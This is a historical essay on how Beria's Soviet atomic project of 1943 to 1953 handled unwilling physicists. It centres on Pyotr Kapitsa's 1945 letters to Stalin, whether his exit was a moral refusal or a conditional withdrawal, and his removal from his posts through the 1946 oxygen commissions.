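# How the Soviet atomic project under Beria handled reluctant scientists

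## The Soviet bomb project and its scientists, 1943 to 1953

The Soviet atomic bomb project began in 1943 as a single laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov and became the country's first priority after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. It led to a fission test in August 1949 and a thermonuclear test in August 1953. Lavrenty Beria, whom Joseph Stalin had put in charge of the secret police in 1938, ran the project from late 1944 until his arrest in June 1953. The project could not proceed without physicists, but some of them did not want to work for Beria, or did not want to build the bomb at all. Less than ten years earlier, the secret police had imprisoned or shot many of their colleagues.

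### What the physicists had lived through

Soviet physics was strong and fairly open in the 1920s and early 1930s. Abram Ioffe's Physico-Technical Institute in Leningrad trained most of the people who later led the bomb project, and a sister institute in Kharkiv, Ukraine, took in foreign researchers. In a 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Rudolf Peierls recalled that Western scientists could meet their Soviet colleagues until 1937, when the regime made personal contact virtually impossible.

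By then foreign contact could count as evidence of a crime. Ivan Obreimov, who organised the Kharkiv institute and directed it until 1933, had travelled to Germany, Holland and England and invited foreigners to work with him. In July 1938 the NKVD, the commissariat that ran both the secret police and the labour camps, arrested him for espionage, partly because of those invitations, according to the Iofe Center's *Obreimov Ivan Vasilievich*. In December 1937 the NKVD had also arrested Friedrich Houtermans, a German communist who had fled to Kharkiv from the Gestapo in 1935. The Soviet authorities handed him to the Gestapo in May 1940, according to Shifman's *Introduction to Collection "Physics in a Mad World" (an Abridged Version)* (2015).

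These arrests were part of the Great Purge. *The Scale, Structure and Trends of Development*, by the historian Oleg Khlevnyuk, cites an official count of almost 700,000 people executed by the state between August 1937 and November 1938. The New Statesman reports that more than 100 physicists were arrested in Leningrad alone in 1937 and 1938. *The 1936-1937 Purge of Soviet Astronomers* (McCutcheon, 2017) counts more than two dozen arrests in sixteen months among the country's about 200 professional astronomers.

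In Kharkiv the NKVD built a case against an alleged counter-revolutionary group around the theorist Lev Landau. The Ukrainian Week's *A hotbed of physicists* names three alleged members, Lev Shubnikov, Vadim Gorsky and Lev Rosenkevich, all of whom died in the case. Shubnikov, who was 36, had already made pioneering discoveries in magnetism and low-temperature physics, according to Physics Today's *The life and fate of a Soviet physicist* (2010). Landau spent a year in prison. *Tachyons Before Tachyons* (2025) reports that after the Kyiv physicist Lev Strum was arrested in 1936, the authorities exiled his wife to the Arkhangelsk region and later arrested her too.

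Scarce skills did not protect people from execution in 1937. Khlevnyuk points out that many of those killed were able-bodied specialists of the sort that the NKVD's own building projects badly needed, and he concludes that the political motive outranked the economic one. Beria took over the NKVD in November 1938, as the mass executions were ending, so most of these deaths occurred under his predecessor, Nikolai Yezhov. That probably mattered little to a physicist who later had to report to Beria.

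### A small effort, 1943 to 1945

Nuclear research stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. Institutes moved east, physicists turned to war work, and Kurchatov demagnetised submarines to protect them from mines. Stalin restarted the work on 28 September 1942, prompted partly by intelligence from abroad. His order, *Decree No. 2352 cc of the State Committee of Defence* (1942, Wilson Center Digital Archive), required the Academy of Sciences to set up a special laboratory and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible.

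Ioffe declined to lead the effort, citing his age, and the job went to Kurchatov, who hesitated. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway describes Kurchatov's doubts as practical. Kurchatov wanted to help win the war, thought a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time, and was unsure that he was the right man for the job.

The project started slowly. In February 1943, the *Report of the Secretariat of Council of the People’s Commissars of USSR* (Wilson Center Digital Archive) listed a laboratory in Kazan, on the premises of Ioffe's evacuated institute, and an isotope-separation apparatus that existed only as a draft, although the deadline had been 1 January. The laboratory soon moved to Moscow under the name Laboratory No. 2, and its staff returned from the places where the war had sent them. The theorist Isaak Pomeranchuk, for instance, had gone to Armenia to help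 start a cosmic-ray station, and joined Kurchatov in May 1943 (*The Life and Legacy of Pomeranchuk*).

The worst shortage was uranium. Kurchatov wanted 200 tonnes of the pure metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for an industrial one, but he had 700 grams of powder. The Soviet scientist Zhores Medvedev writes in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that donkeys carried ore out of the Central Asian mountains, and that the industry had only 500 people at the end of 1944 because nobody would volunteer for the mines. On 8 December 1944 Stalin transferred uranium mining to the NKVD, which could force people to work. At about the same time, Beria took over responsibility for the whole project from Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister.

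The Soviet atomic project was still small in early 1945. Holloway estimates that it had about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, and in May Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more at Kurchatov's laboratory.

### The chain of command after Hiroshima

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the decree that turned this research effort into a crash industrial programme. The decree, translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), created a nine-man Special Committee chaired by Beria. Two members were physicists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, and the rest were politicians and industrial or police managers. The decree placed the First Chief Directorate under the committee to supervise the research institutes, design offices and factories. A Technical Council, made up mostly of scientists, examined proposals before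 they reached the committee.

Stalin kept the final say, since he had to approve the committee's work plan, but Beria's powers were otherwise very wide. His committee could issue binding directives to other government departments. It had its own staff and its own account at the State Bank, and it set the size of the Directorate's workforce. Beria personally took charge of all foreign intelligence on atomic matters. The decree also barred every other organisation and individual from interfering in the Directorate's work, or asking about it, without special permission from Stalin's State Defence Committee, the wartime cabinet. A scientist with a grievance therefore had almost nowhere to take it except to Beria's committee or to Stalin himself.

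Four men below Beria matter most for what follows:

- Igor Kurchatov was scientific director of the whole project, and advised on everything from uranium enrichment to the plutonium reactors.
- Yulii Khariton, who had taken his doctorate at Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford, led the design of the bomb itself.
- Boris Vannikov gave up his post as People's Commissar of Munitions to run the First Chief Directorate.
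- Avraami Zavenyagin, a former plant manager and a general in the NKVD, was Vannikov's first deputy.

Vannikov was also Beria's deputy on the Special Committee and chairman of the Technical Council, and Zavenyagin and Kurchatov sat on both bodies. The levels therefore overlapped considerably, and a decision could pass from the top of the government to a factory through very few people.

KB-11 (Design Bureau No. 11) was the weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, also called Arzamas-16. Stalin set its tasks in a resolution of 21 June 1946, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), which refers to atomic bombs throughout as "jet engines". Khariton and the administrator Pavel Zernov ran the bureau under Kurchatov's scientific leadership, and all three had to report to the Special Committee every month. Stalin allowed one month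 to choose the staff and two weeks to devise a security system. Viktor Abakumov, head of the MGB, the ministry that had taken over the secret police, was partly responsible for devising that system. Each nuclear plant also had an official called "Beria's representative", who acted as a kind of deputy director and monitored the plant.

At least one theorist was assigned to the project rather than invited to join. In *Remembering Nikolai Nikolaevich Bogoliubov* (2009), the theorist recalls being summoned one March day to the institute's security department and told of a transfer to "Lab-2", a name that by then served as cover for the First Chief Directorate. Yet Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that people could refuse, and that some did, though it would have been dangerous to give their reasons in public. Both accounts may well be right, since a well-known physicist could decline more easily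 than a junior one whose institute had already signed the papers.

The resolution of June 1946 set 1 January 1948 as the date for a ground test of the plutonium bomb, but the project missed it by almost twenty months. Beria was present when the first Soviet fission bomb exploded on 29 August 1949 near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, with a yield of about 20 kilotons. Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors arrested Beria on 26 June. Beria was in prison when the first Soviet thermonuclear test, of about 400 kilotons, took place at the same site in August. Stalin's successors had him executed in December.

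### Scarce skill and mass labour

According to official figures for 1951 cited by Holloway, more than 600,000 people were involved in the project in some way. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany. More than 100,000 prospected and mined inside the Soviet Union, and more than 200,000 worked in construction. That leaves about 100,000 for the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants, the plutonium works and similar sites, and most of them were not scientists either.

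Very few people worked on the tasks that needed rare skill. These tasks included calculating the critical mass (the smallest quantity of material that will sustain an explosive chain reaction), designing a reactor that turns uranium into plutonium, and shaping explosive charges so that their shock wave compresses a plutonium core evenly. Spies supplied a description of the American bomb, but Peierls notes that Khariton's group had to check all of it because they could not be sure it was reliable.

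The scientists had no such help with the thermonuclear bomb. A group under Yakov Zeldovich worked out a first design, and Kurchatov asked the theorist Igor Tamm to check the calculation. Tamm's group concluded that the design would not work. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, then proposed a different design, which Vitaly Ginzburg improved and which became the bomb tested in August 1953. No plan could have specified Sakharov's idea in advance, and if he had kept it to himself, people outside the group would not have known.

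Beria also could not judge what the scientists were giving him. Holloway tells a story of Beria visiting the plutonium plant and asking the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov how he knew the metal in front of him was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel it, because plutonium is warm. Beria replied that someone could have heated it up. Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it stayed warm, and Beria walked off.

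The project had no large reserve of such people to draw on. In *Stalin's scientists*, a review of a book of biographies of more than a dozen leading Soviet scientists, Siddiqi (2014) says that almost all of them worked on the bomb in some way.

Digging, hauling and building were another matter, and here the state used prisoners on a great scale. After 1946 the camps belonged to the Interior Ministry, the renamed NKVD, and its construction arm built the sites. Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy at Laboratory No. 2, said in 1989 that even the Moscow laboratory had a prison in its grounds, with machine-gun towers at the corners of the wall. Medvedev gives these numbers for the main sites:

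| Site | Purpose | Prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Combine No. 6, Central Asia | Uranium mining and processing | 2,295 in August 1945; 7,210 of 18,000 workers in 1950 |
| Chelyabinsk-40, Urals | Plutonium production | 10,000 in July 1946; 20,376 by the end of 1947 |
| KB-11, Sarov | Bomb design and assembly | More than 10,000 by the end of 1947 |
| Sverdlovsk-44, Urals | Uranium enrichment | 10,000 in August 1949; more than 18,000 in 1950–51 |

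Medvedev wrote of "millions of prisoners" in his Moscow Times article *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, which is hard to credit. His own counts for these four sites, which are more reliable, come to some tens of thousands at any one time, and Khlevnyuk puts the entire population of Soviet camps, colonies and prisons in 1950 at about 2.7 million.

The state treated these workers as replaceable. Prisoners who finished their sentences at Sarov knew where the laboratory was, so on 7 December 1948 the Interior Ministry ordered 2,000 of them to a special camp in the Magadan region of the Soviet Far East. The project's leaders showed the same attitude in January 1949, when corroded tubes forced the operators to shut down the plutonium reactor at Chelyabinsk-40. The operators could have dropped the uranium safely into a pool beneath the reactor, but this would have damaged fuel that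 they could not replace. Beria, Vannikov, Zavenyagin and Kurchatov chose to save the fuel. Over 39 days the male staff and thousands of prisoners removed about 39,000 radioactive uranium blocks, largely by hand. Nobody published a count of the prisoners who fell ill. Kurchatov examined blocks himself in the reactor hall, and Medvedev believes that the radiation shortened his life.

### Refusal and related terms

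The Interior Ministry could replace labourers who refused to dig, so they did not threaten the project's timetable, but an unwilling physicist might. How serious the threat was depended on what he was unwilling to do.

**Refusal** means declining to do the work whatever terms the state offers. An imaginary physicist who refuses might say, "I will not work on this weapon for any salary or under any chief."

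**Conditional withdrawal** means leaving, or threatening to leave, because the state has not met one's terms, while still accepting the goal. A scientist might say, "The country needs this reactor, but I am going back to my university on Monday unless I get my own laboratory." If some offer would bring the person back, this is a dispute over terms and not a refusal, and the state can settle it by meeting the terms or by finding someone who asks for less.

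**Reluctant compliance** means doing the assigned work without believing in it, and often doing no more than the assignment requires. A scientist might say, "You will have the integrals by Friday, and please do not ask me what else I could calculate." Such compliance is the hardest of the three to detect because the integrals arrive on time and are correct, and a superior who knows less physics cannot see the ideas the scientist did not pursue.

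A state **neutralises refusal** when it ensures that a scientist's unwillingness neither delays the project nor spreads to others. The scientist need not change his mind. For example, a colleague might take over his work within a month, which prevents the delay, and nobody at the institute might mention his refusal again, which keeps it from spreading. A government can achieve one without the other. If it shoots the only person who can do a calculation, it may frighten everyone else into line and still lose a year. If it replaces him quickly and leaves him in peace, it loses no time, but his colleagues learn that they can safely refuse.

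## What Kapitsa refused, and why

Pyotr Kapitsa is the Soviet physicist most often credited with refusing to build the bomb for Stalin. He left the Special Committee at his own request in December 1945, after four months. Whether that amounted to refusal is much less clear, and two historians who worked from his letters doubt it: David Holloway, in a 1990 essay for The New York Review of Books, and Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*.

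### His standing before 1945

In the summer of 1945, few scientists stood higher with the regime than Kapitsa, then 51. He had spent thirteen years with Rutherford in Cambridge, until the Soviet authorities stopped him from returning there after a visit home in 1934. Since then he had run the Institute of Physical Problems in Moscow, where he discovered superfluidity, the ability of very cold liquid helium to flow without friction.

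His official favour, however, came largely from his work on oxygen. Factories obtain oxygen by liquefying air and then letting it evaporate, since oxygen and nitrogen boil at different temperatures. Compressed air cools as it expands, and after enough rounds of compression and expansion it turns liquid. The usual plant forced air at about 200 atmospheres through a narrow opening. Kapitsa made the expanding air drive a turbine, so that it gave up energy as work and cooled further for the same drop in pressure. Other engineers had thought of this, but nobody had built a turbine that ran efficiently in such cold. Kapitsa and Rubinin's *Pyotr Leonidovich Kapitsa* (1994), a Russian collection of memoirs and documents, explains that cold air is so dense that the right design lies somewhere between a steam turbine and a water turbine. His 1938 rotor was 8 centimetres across, weighed 250 grams and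 turned 40,000 times a minute, and the plant needed only 9 atmospheres.

Getting the machine into production took much longer than inventing it. The government told a Moscow factory to make ten by the end of 1939, but the factory also had its ordinary quota to fill, and Kapitsa did not see the first one running until the summer of 1940. In April 1943 he complained to Molotov that he was working as a mule driver with neither a stick nor a switch, and asked for official power over the whole effort. Within a month the government had put him at the head of a new chief department for oxygen, Glavkislorod. Its large plant at Balashikha, near Moscow, opened in the autumn of 1944 and was soon producing forty tonnes of liquid oxygen a day, about a sixth of the Soviet total. The wartime oxygen went to the air force and into explosives, so Kapitsa was already doing military work. He won Stalin Prizes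 in 1941 and 1943, and in the spring of 1945 the state made him a Hero of Socialist Labour, its highest civilian honour.

Kapitsa was used to writing to the country's leaders, often rudely. Kozhevnikov counts 45 letters to Stalin and roughly fifty each to several other politicians. In 1936 Kapitsa called the deputy premier responsible for science, and the rest of the government, bumblers for failing to get a two-storey house built on time. The leaders were surprisingly tolerant of this, perhaps because they thought of him as half a foreigner. The letters sometimes got him what he wanted. In January 1945 he began asking Stalin to enlarge the oxygen department, and on 29 September Stalin signed an order that did so and also gave Kapitsa the duties of a competing agency.

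### The letter of 3 October

Four days after that success, Kapitsa asked to resign. M. K. Sukov, the head of the competing agency, had written to Stalin in August accusing Kapitsa of acting like a monopolist and obstructing every low-temperature machine except his own. Beria quoted from Sukov's letter at a government meeting and proposed Sukov as Kapitsa's deputy. Kapitsa protested to Georgy Malenkov, the senior party official who supervised the oxygen department. When Malenkov would not intervene, Kapitsa wrote to Stalin on 3 October. This letter, the first of the two famous ones, grew out of the dispute about oxygen, and Kapitsa brought up the bomb project as another place where he had to put up with Beria.

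Kapitsa complained of Beria's rudeness, then made a broader argument about the status of scientists. In the old Russia, he wrote, a patriarch had stood beside the emperor because the church was then the bearer of culture. The patriarchs' time had passed, but a country still needed leaders in the sphere of ideas, and sooner or later it would have to raise scientists to that rank. Otherwise they would not always serve with enthusiasm. America could buy such people, he added, but the Soviet Union could not. Meanwhile, he wrote, it was time for men like Beria to start learning respect for scientists. Kapitsa also praised Stalin as a scholar and thinker in the line of Lenin.

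Kapitsa's remark about enthusiasm was shrewd, since he was in effect warning of reluctant compliance. Yet his remedy was to give scientists higher rank. Holloway thinks Kapitsa brought home from Cambridge the English intellectual elite's sense of the prestige and authority it was due, rather than a democratic outlook, and the patriarch passage fits that view well. Kapitsa wrote that since the time for patriarchs had not yet come, he would rather be a monk, and he asked Stalin to release him from both the oxygen department and the atomic project.

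### The letter of 25 November

Stalin did not answer. Kapitsa wrote again on 25 November, this time almost entirely about the bomb, and in much more detail. He made these proposals:

- The project should draw up a two-year plan for building the industrial plants, while experiments and theoretical work continued.
- It was short of materials and specialists, so it should concentrate them on one chosen route.
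- One person should make the decisions, as a commander-in-chief does, with a small council to advise him.
- The state should choose leaders by what they had accomplished, not by what they promised.
- An administrator's order should need a scientist's signature before it took effect. Kapitsa compared these scientists to the army's commissars, who had at times countersigned commanders' orders.
- Soviet scientists should look for a cheaper and quicker way to the bomb than the one the Americans had taken.

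The best-known passage concerns Beria. He, Malenkov and the economic planner Nikolai Voznesensky behaved like supermen on the committee, Kapitsa wrote, and Beria was the worst. Kapitsa did not mind Beria holding the conductor's baton. But a scientist should play first violin, because the violin sets the tone for the orchestra, and a conductor ought to be able to read the score. Beria could not. (His exchange with Alexandrov over the warm plutonium, a few years later, suggests that Kapitsa had a point.)

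Kapitsa's technical advice is harder to defend. Kurchatov was doing nearly the opposite of what he recommended. He developed graphite and heavy-water reactors side by side, along with several methods of separating isotopes, and the project often gave two groups similar tasks to compare their results. Kapitsa thought this wasteful. Kozhevnikov suggests that Beria may have wanted the duplication because it kept the scientists dependent on the centre. But pursuing several methods also protected the project if any one of them failed, and the Americans had done the same for that reason. Copying a design that had already worked must have looked safer still to people who would have to answer to Stalin if the bomb failed. Beria personally controlled the foreign intelligence, and Kapitsa may not have known how much of the American design was in Soviet hands.

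Kapitsa closed the letter by asking again to leave the Special Committee and its Technical Council. He explained that he felt responsible for the whole enterprise but had no power to run it his way. In a postscript he said that he wanted Beria to see the letter, since it was useful criticism and not a denunciation. He added that he would have told Beria this in person if Beria had not been so hard to see. In December Stalin released him from both bodies and left him in charge of oxygen production.

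### The story of a moral refusal

Until a large selection of Kapitsa's letters came out in Moscow in 1989, people abroad had little but contradictory rumours to go on. Time magazine reported early on that Stalin had told Kapitsa to "build whatever you need" for atomic research. Spruch (1979) recalled in *Pyotr Kapitza, octogenarian dissident* that some people later took him for the father of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. But after Stalin's death, American scientists came back from Moscow saying that Kapitsa had been under house arrest since 1946 because he had refused to work on nuclear weapons. The New York Times printed their account, and the Jewish Telegraphic Agency passed it on.

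Even this report does not claim that Kapitsa objected to nuclear weapons as such. The reason it gives, qualified by "allegedly", is that a scientist must judge the direction of his own research. That reason concerns who should be in charge of science, and it sounds rather like a third-hand version of the argument about patriarchs. Rumours of the November letter had circulated among Soviet physicists for decades, and the conductor who could not read the score had become a stock joke, so a garbled version could easily have reached visiting Americans.

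Holloway suggests that the story of Kapitsa's moral refusal began as a smear by Beria, whom Kapitsa had criticised. By Holloway's account, Stalin showed the letter to Beria, who then spread the word that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and did not want to work on the bomb. When this reached the West, some people took it as praise. If Holloway is right, the moral explanation may still be true, but its wide circulation is very weak evidence for it.

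Kurchatov's notes, written after he met Stalin, Molotov and Beria on 25 January 1946, show a trace of the same suspicion. The conversation had turned to the physicists Kapitsa, Ioffe, Abram Alikhanov and Sergei Vavilov. Someone questioned the usefulness of Kapitsa's work, and there were misgivings about whom the four men worked for and whether their activity benefited the motherland. Kurchatov did not make clear who raised the matter. The meeting took place a few weeks after Kapitsa's release, which fits Holloway's account of Beria's campaign. But Alikhanov was running a reactor laboratory for the project at the time, so doubts about a man's loyalty did not mean that he had refused anything.

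The closest thing to a recorded refusal comes from the memoirs of Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country after Stalin. In the extract published as Time's *Special Section*, he recalls asking Kapitsa why he would not work on something of military significance. Kapitsa replied that scientists are like artists and want people to talk about their work. He wanted to be famous, but military research is secret, so a scientist who takes it up is shut away in an institute and his name disappears from print. Khrushchev answered that the country had no choice but to arm itself, and Kapitsa said, "Not I, I refuse to have anything to do with military matters." Khrushchev was upset, and says Stalin would have drawn a very different conclusion from what Kapitsa said.

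This exchange took place under Khrushchev, though people sometimes cite it as proof of what happened in 1945 under a different leader. Khrushchev connects it with a request to travel that he turned down after Kurchatov's trip to England in 1956, and he admits that he reconstructed the words from memory. More importantly, he remembered Kapitsa's reason as a desire for fame. Kapitsa may have had a moral objection and given Khrushchev a harmless excuse because stating such reasons openly was dangerous, but he would have said the same thing if he meant it. By Holloway's account, Kapitsa liked the limelight, so the reason he gave is quite believable.

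Kapitsa's later reputation probably helped spread the moral interpretation of his refusal. He took part in the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament, and at one of them he refused to sign a condemnation of Sakharov that the other four Soviet academicians present signed. This makes it easy to assume that he had also refused Stalin a weapon thirty years earlier.

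### A protest, or a bid for command

Holloway concludes from the letters that Kapitsa opposed Beria's heavy-handed management and the policy of copying the United States, not a Soviet bomb itself. Kapitsa's earlier views, as far as they are known, fit this conclusion. His son Sergei recalled, in PBS's *Interview Transcript*, that Kapitsa had spoken openly about an atomic bomb in a 1941 speech on what science could do for the war effort. When Soviet leaders consulted him in 1942, he was unsure that a bomb was possible and doubted that Kurchatov could manage the job, both practical concerns. He also seems to have believed in the state he served. In 1936 he wrote to Niels Bohr that Soviet society was better organised than any in the capitalist world. He probably expected the police to read that letter, though Kozhevnikov considers it honest.

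Holloway's own essay shows that Kapitsa fitted his arguments to his reader. When he pleaded with Stalin for the imprisoned Landau, he dwelt on the loss to Soviet science and conceded that a guilty man should answer for his crimes. A moral case against the bomb would have been useless with Stalin and possibly fatal, so its absence from two letters to Stalin is weak evidence that Kapitsa had no moral objection.

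What Kapitsa wrote is better evidence of his motives than what he left out. He volunteered a plan for building the bomb sooner, which he had no need to do if he wanted no part in it. Ioffe had declined to lead the project in 1942 by citing his age, and Kapitsa had an excellent excuse in the oxygen department, which Stalin had just enlarged. He also did not usually hide behind pretexts. When officials asked him in 1935 to state in the Soviet press that he was working in Moscow for his own personal reasons, he told Molotov flatly that he could not say what he did not think. The risks were greater by 1945, after the purges, but he had quieter ways out than a letter insulting Beria.

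Kozhevnikov goes further than Holloway. He suspects that Kapitsa's requests to resign were largely rhetoric, and that his real message was that he could do the job better if he had more power. The November proposals are consistent with this reading. Kapitsa wanted a single decision-maker, and he wanted the state to choose its leaders on their record. He and Kurchatov were the only scientists on the committee. Kurchatov had not counted as a top physicist before his appointment, as critics often said, while the state had just decorated Kapitsa for creating an industry. In the same letter Kapitsa reminded Stalin that his oxygen machine had gone into production only because he had become head of the organisation responsible. Kapitsa's son, asked whether Beria had been suspicious of his father, replied that the two men "were rivals".

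The 1943 precedent also supports Kozhevnikov's argument. Kapitsa complained that year that he could not get things done without authority, and a month later he headed a government department. This gave him good reason to think that complaining was an effective way to deal with Stalin.

But in 1943 he had asked for power in so many words. In November 1945 he asked to be let go, "very insistently", and for the second time. Kozhevnikov himself puts the bid for command as a conditional: *if* Kapitsa intended it, he had strayed into political intrigue, where Stalin and Beria were far more skilled. The postscript is awkward for this reading too, since someone manoeuvring against Beria would not normally ask Stalin to show him the letter. (Then again, Stalin was likely to show it to him anyway, and asking for it made Kapitsa look candid.)

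Holloway and Kozhevnikov may not disagree much. Kapitsa believed that scientists should have authority over scientific work, and it would have been out of character for him to think another scientist better suited to hold it. The two accounts differ mainly over what would have kept him in the project. Holloway's account suggests that civility from Beria, a scientist's countersignature and a more original plan might have been enough, while Kozhevnikov's suggests that he would have wanted command, or something close to it. On either account, he would probably have stayed if offered the right terms.

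### His later offers of military research

Kapitsa's conduct after 1945 offers some evidence about why he refused. By the end of August 1946 he had lost the oxygen department and his institute, and he was soon doing experiments at his country house outside Moscow. From there he wrote to Stalin in August 1948 and December 1950, and to Malenkov in June 1950, trying to interest them in his new research, particularly its military significance. According to Holloway, he was working on directed-energy beams that could defend against aircraft and missiles.

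These offers, together with his wartime oxygen work, more or less rule out a general objection to weapons work as the reason for his refusal in 1945. He may still have objected to nuclear weapons in particular. A beam that brings down a bomber is a defensive weapon, and someone appalled by Hiroshima might have wanted to build one. Kapitsa was also out of favour and short of equipment, and promising military value was probably the surest way to get a politician's attention. The offers are therefore better evidence of what he would do under pressure than of what he believed.

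They are also hard to reconcile with the conversation that Khrushchev remembered. A few years before Kapitsa told Khrushchev that he would have nothing to do with military matters, he had been promoting the military uses of his work to Malenkov. He may have changed his mind, or Khrushchev may have made the refusal sound more absolute than it was. The simplest explanation is that Kapitsa got his institute back in 1955 and no longer had to offer weapons research in order to work. If so, his willingness to do military work depended on his circumstances in the 1950s, much as it had in 1945.

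### Refusal or conditional withdrawal

Kapitsa's conduct in 1945 is best described as conditional withdrawal. He accepted the goal, told Stalin what was wrong with the way the committee pursued it, and asked to leave if nothing changed. A reluctant complier would have kept his opinion of Beria to himself. Kapitsa's case shows how Stalin treated a famous scientist who wanted the project run differently, but it is weak evidence about the fate of anyone who rejected the bomb itself.

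The moral reading could still be true, but it depends on three claims that nobody has established. The technical advice in the November letter would have to be a pretext, including the two-year plan and the complaint about scattered resources. Kapitsa would have to have been ready to turn down a project that followed his own plan under his own command, since otherwise he was only holding out for better terms. And he would have to have worked on beam weapons because he saw a moral difference between defending a city and destroying one, rather than because he needed patronage. The evidence most likely to settle the question would be private, such as a diary entry from 1945 or 1946, or a friend's memory of a conversation in which Kapitsa objected to the bomb and not just to Beria. Neither Holloway nor Kozhevnikov, who had access to Kapitsa's own archive, cites any such evidence.

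## Removal without arrest: how Kapitsa lost his posts

Leaving the Special Committee in December 1945 did Kapitsa little visible harm at first. He kept his institute and the oxygen department, Glavkislorod, and kept writing to Stalin. By the end of August 1946 he had lost both the institute and the department, after an inquiry into oxygen machinery that had no visible connection to the bomb. Kozhevnikov, who reconstructed the inquiry from the decrees and letters in Kapitsa's archive, found no document proving that Beria arranged it, but he thinks the circumstantial evidence makes it likely.

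### The oxygen commissions

Kapitsa himself asked for the inquiry. The plant at Balashikha made liquid oxygen, but steelmakers wanted large amounts of oxygen gas, and by the spring of 1946 he had designed the last part of a machine to supply it. A government reorganisation that March had made Beria officially responsible for Glavkislorod, so on 2 April Kapitsa had to write to Beria, whom he had insulted, to ask for a state commission to examine the new machine.

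Stalin's only letter to Kapitsa is dated two days later. Kapitsa had recommended L. Gumilevsky's book *Russian Engineers*, and Stalin replied that it was very interesting and would be published soon. He added that he had received all of Kapitsa's letters, that there was much to learn from them, and that he was thinking of meeting Kapitsa some time to discuss them. They never met. Pavel Rubinin, who later became Kapitsa's assistant and edited his letters, believed that the prospect of this meeting drove Beria to act. Holloway accepts this in his essay for The New York Review of Books, and adds that Stalin may well have meant to disturb Beria.

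On 13 April the government appointed a commission under Maksim Saburov, a senior party official. Ten days later its experts reported in Kapitsa's favour, noting only a few slight defects, so this first verdict does not look like Beria's work. On 14 May, instead of acting on the report, the government enlarged the commission and told it to review everything Glavkislorod had done to put Kapitsa's inventions into production. The new members included the ministers for the chemical industry and for heavy machine building, and three engineers, Usyukin, Gersh and Gelperin, whom Kapitsa knew as scientific opponents.

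Kapitsa challenged the engineers in two letters to Stalin dated 19 May, one official and one personal. He also told Stalin that month that he had felt Stalin believed in him as Rutherford once had, and that this was what he needed most. According to Holloway, Stalin had already promised Beria that he would remove Kapitsa.

The experts of the enlarged commission reported on 14 June, with Vyacheslav Malyshev, the machine-building minister, in the chair. They found German machines of the Linde and Fränkl type much more economical than Kapitsa's. They proposed improving his plant and immediately holding an industrial trial of equipment that the Soviet Union had seized in Germany. Malyshev had ordered Kapitsa's oxygen plants for military aviation before the German invasion and had shown no obvious hostility to him. Kapitsa protested that nobody had invited him to the meetings or told him the arguments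 against him, and wrote a long rebuttal.

Saburov's commission then recommended that Kapitsa be removed from Glavkislorod. The metallurgist Ivan Bardin wrote a separate opinion supporting Kapitsa, but it had no effect. Bardin had developed a way of smelting steel with a blast of oxygen, so he spoke for the industry that was supposed to use the machine.

On 17 August Stalin signed a decree that removed Kapitsa from his institute as well. It accused him of failing to build the more efficient gaseous-oxygen plant that the government had ordered, and of spending his time on experiments instead of serving industry. It also cited serious defects in his liquid-oxygen plant and accused him of ignoring foreign innovations and rejecting Soviet specialists' suggestions. Sukov, who had denounced him to Stalin a year earlier, took over Glavkislorod. Anatoly Aleksandrov, a physicist who had studied under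 Ioffe, took over the institute.

The institute belonged to the Academy of Sciences, and legally only the Academy's presidium could dismiss its director. The presidium hurriedly arranged its own review, which reached the same conclusions about oxygen, and dismissed Kapitsa on 20 September. By then Aleksandrov had been reorganising the laboratories for three weeks. Someone wrote by hand on the order removing Kapitsa from the institute's staff that no reason should be given.

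### Why the charge was technical

Some of the criticism may have been fair. Kapitsa had not yet put a large gaseous-oxygen plant into service, and he was hard on competing designs. According to the 1994 collection by Kapitsa and Rubinin, Western industry later came to make more than 50 billion cubic metres of oxygen a year in low-pressure plants with expansion turbines of his type. This shows that the principle was sound, but not that his 1946 machine was better than the German one.

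But the decree went well beyond the gaseous-oxygen machine. The government had approved the liquid-oxygen plant at Balashikha in April 1945 and had decorated Kapitsa and more than a hundred colleagues for it, but now found the same technology seriously defective. Even a bad oxygen plant was no reason to take away an institute known for its research on liquid helium. Sukov's rivalry with Kapitsa could explain the loss of Glavkislorod, but hardly the loss of the institute. Beria's hostility is the obvious explanation for that. The bomb project also had a use for the institute's laboratories, which may have been a second motive, although no document records this.

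If Beria did want Kapitsa out, a finding about oxygen suited him better than a charge of disloyalty. A disloyalty case would normally have led to an arrest, which Stalin seems to have ruled out. It would also have raised the question of why the state had made him a Hero of Socialist Labour only fifteen months before, and any honest account of the offence would have mentioned a secret project. Because Kapitsa was famous abroad, his arrest would have been news there, unlike a change of management in the Soviet oxygen industry.

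A technical inquiry also gave other people their own reasons to take part. Sukov wanted the job, the three engineers disagreed with Kapitsa about machinery, and the ministers had to worry about production. The Academy's officials could sign a finding about oxygen whether or not they believed it. Beria did not have to ask any of them to invent a crime. Kapitsa had to spend the summer arguing that his plant was economical, and an appeal to Stalin about Beria's motives would have looked like a way of avoiding that question.

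The pretext, an experts' report, was also easier to reverse than a conviction, because a later government could withdraw it without explaining why the police had locked up an innocent man. Probably nobody planned this in 1946, but it made Kapitsa's return simpler.

The inquiry probably did not deceive many physicists. Many had heard rumours of Kapitsa's November letter and could guess why a critic of Beria was suddenly being judged a poor engineer. They may therefore still have taken the inquiry as a warning against criticising Beria, even though the decree never named that as the offence.

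### "Don't you touch him"

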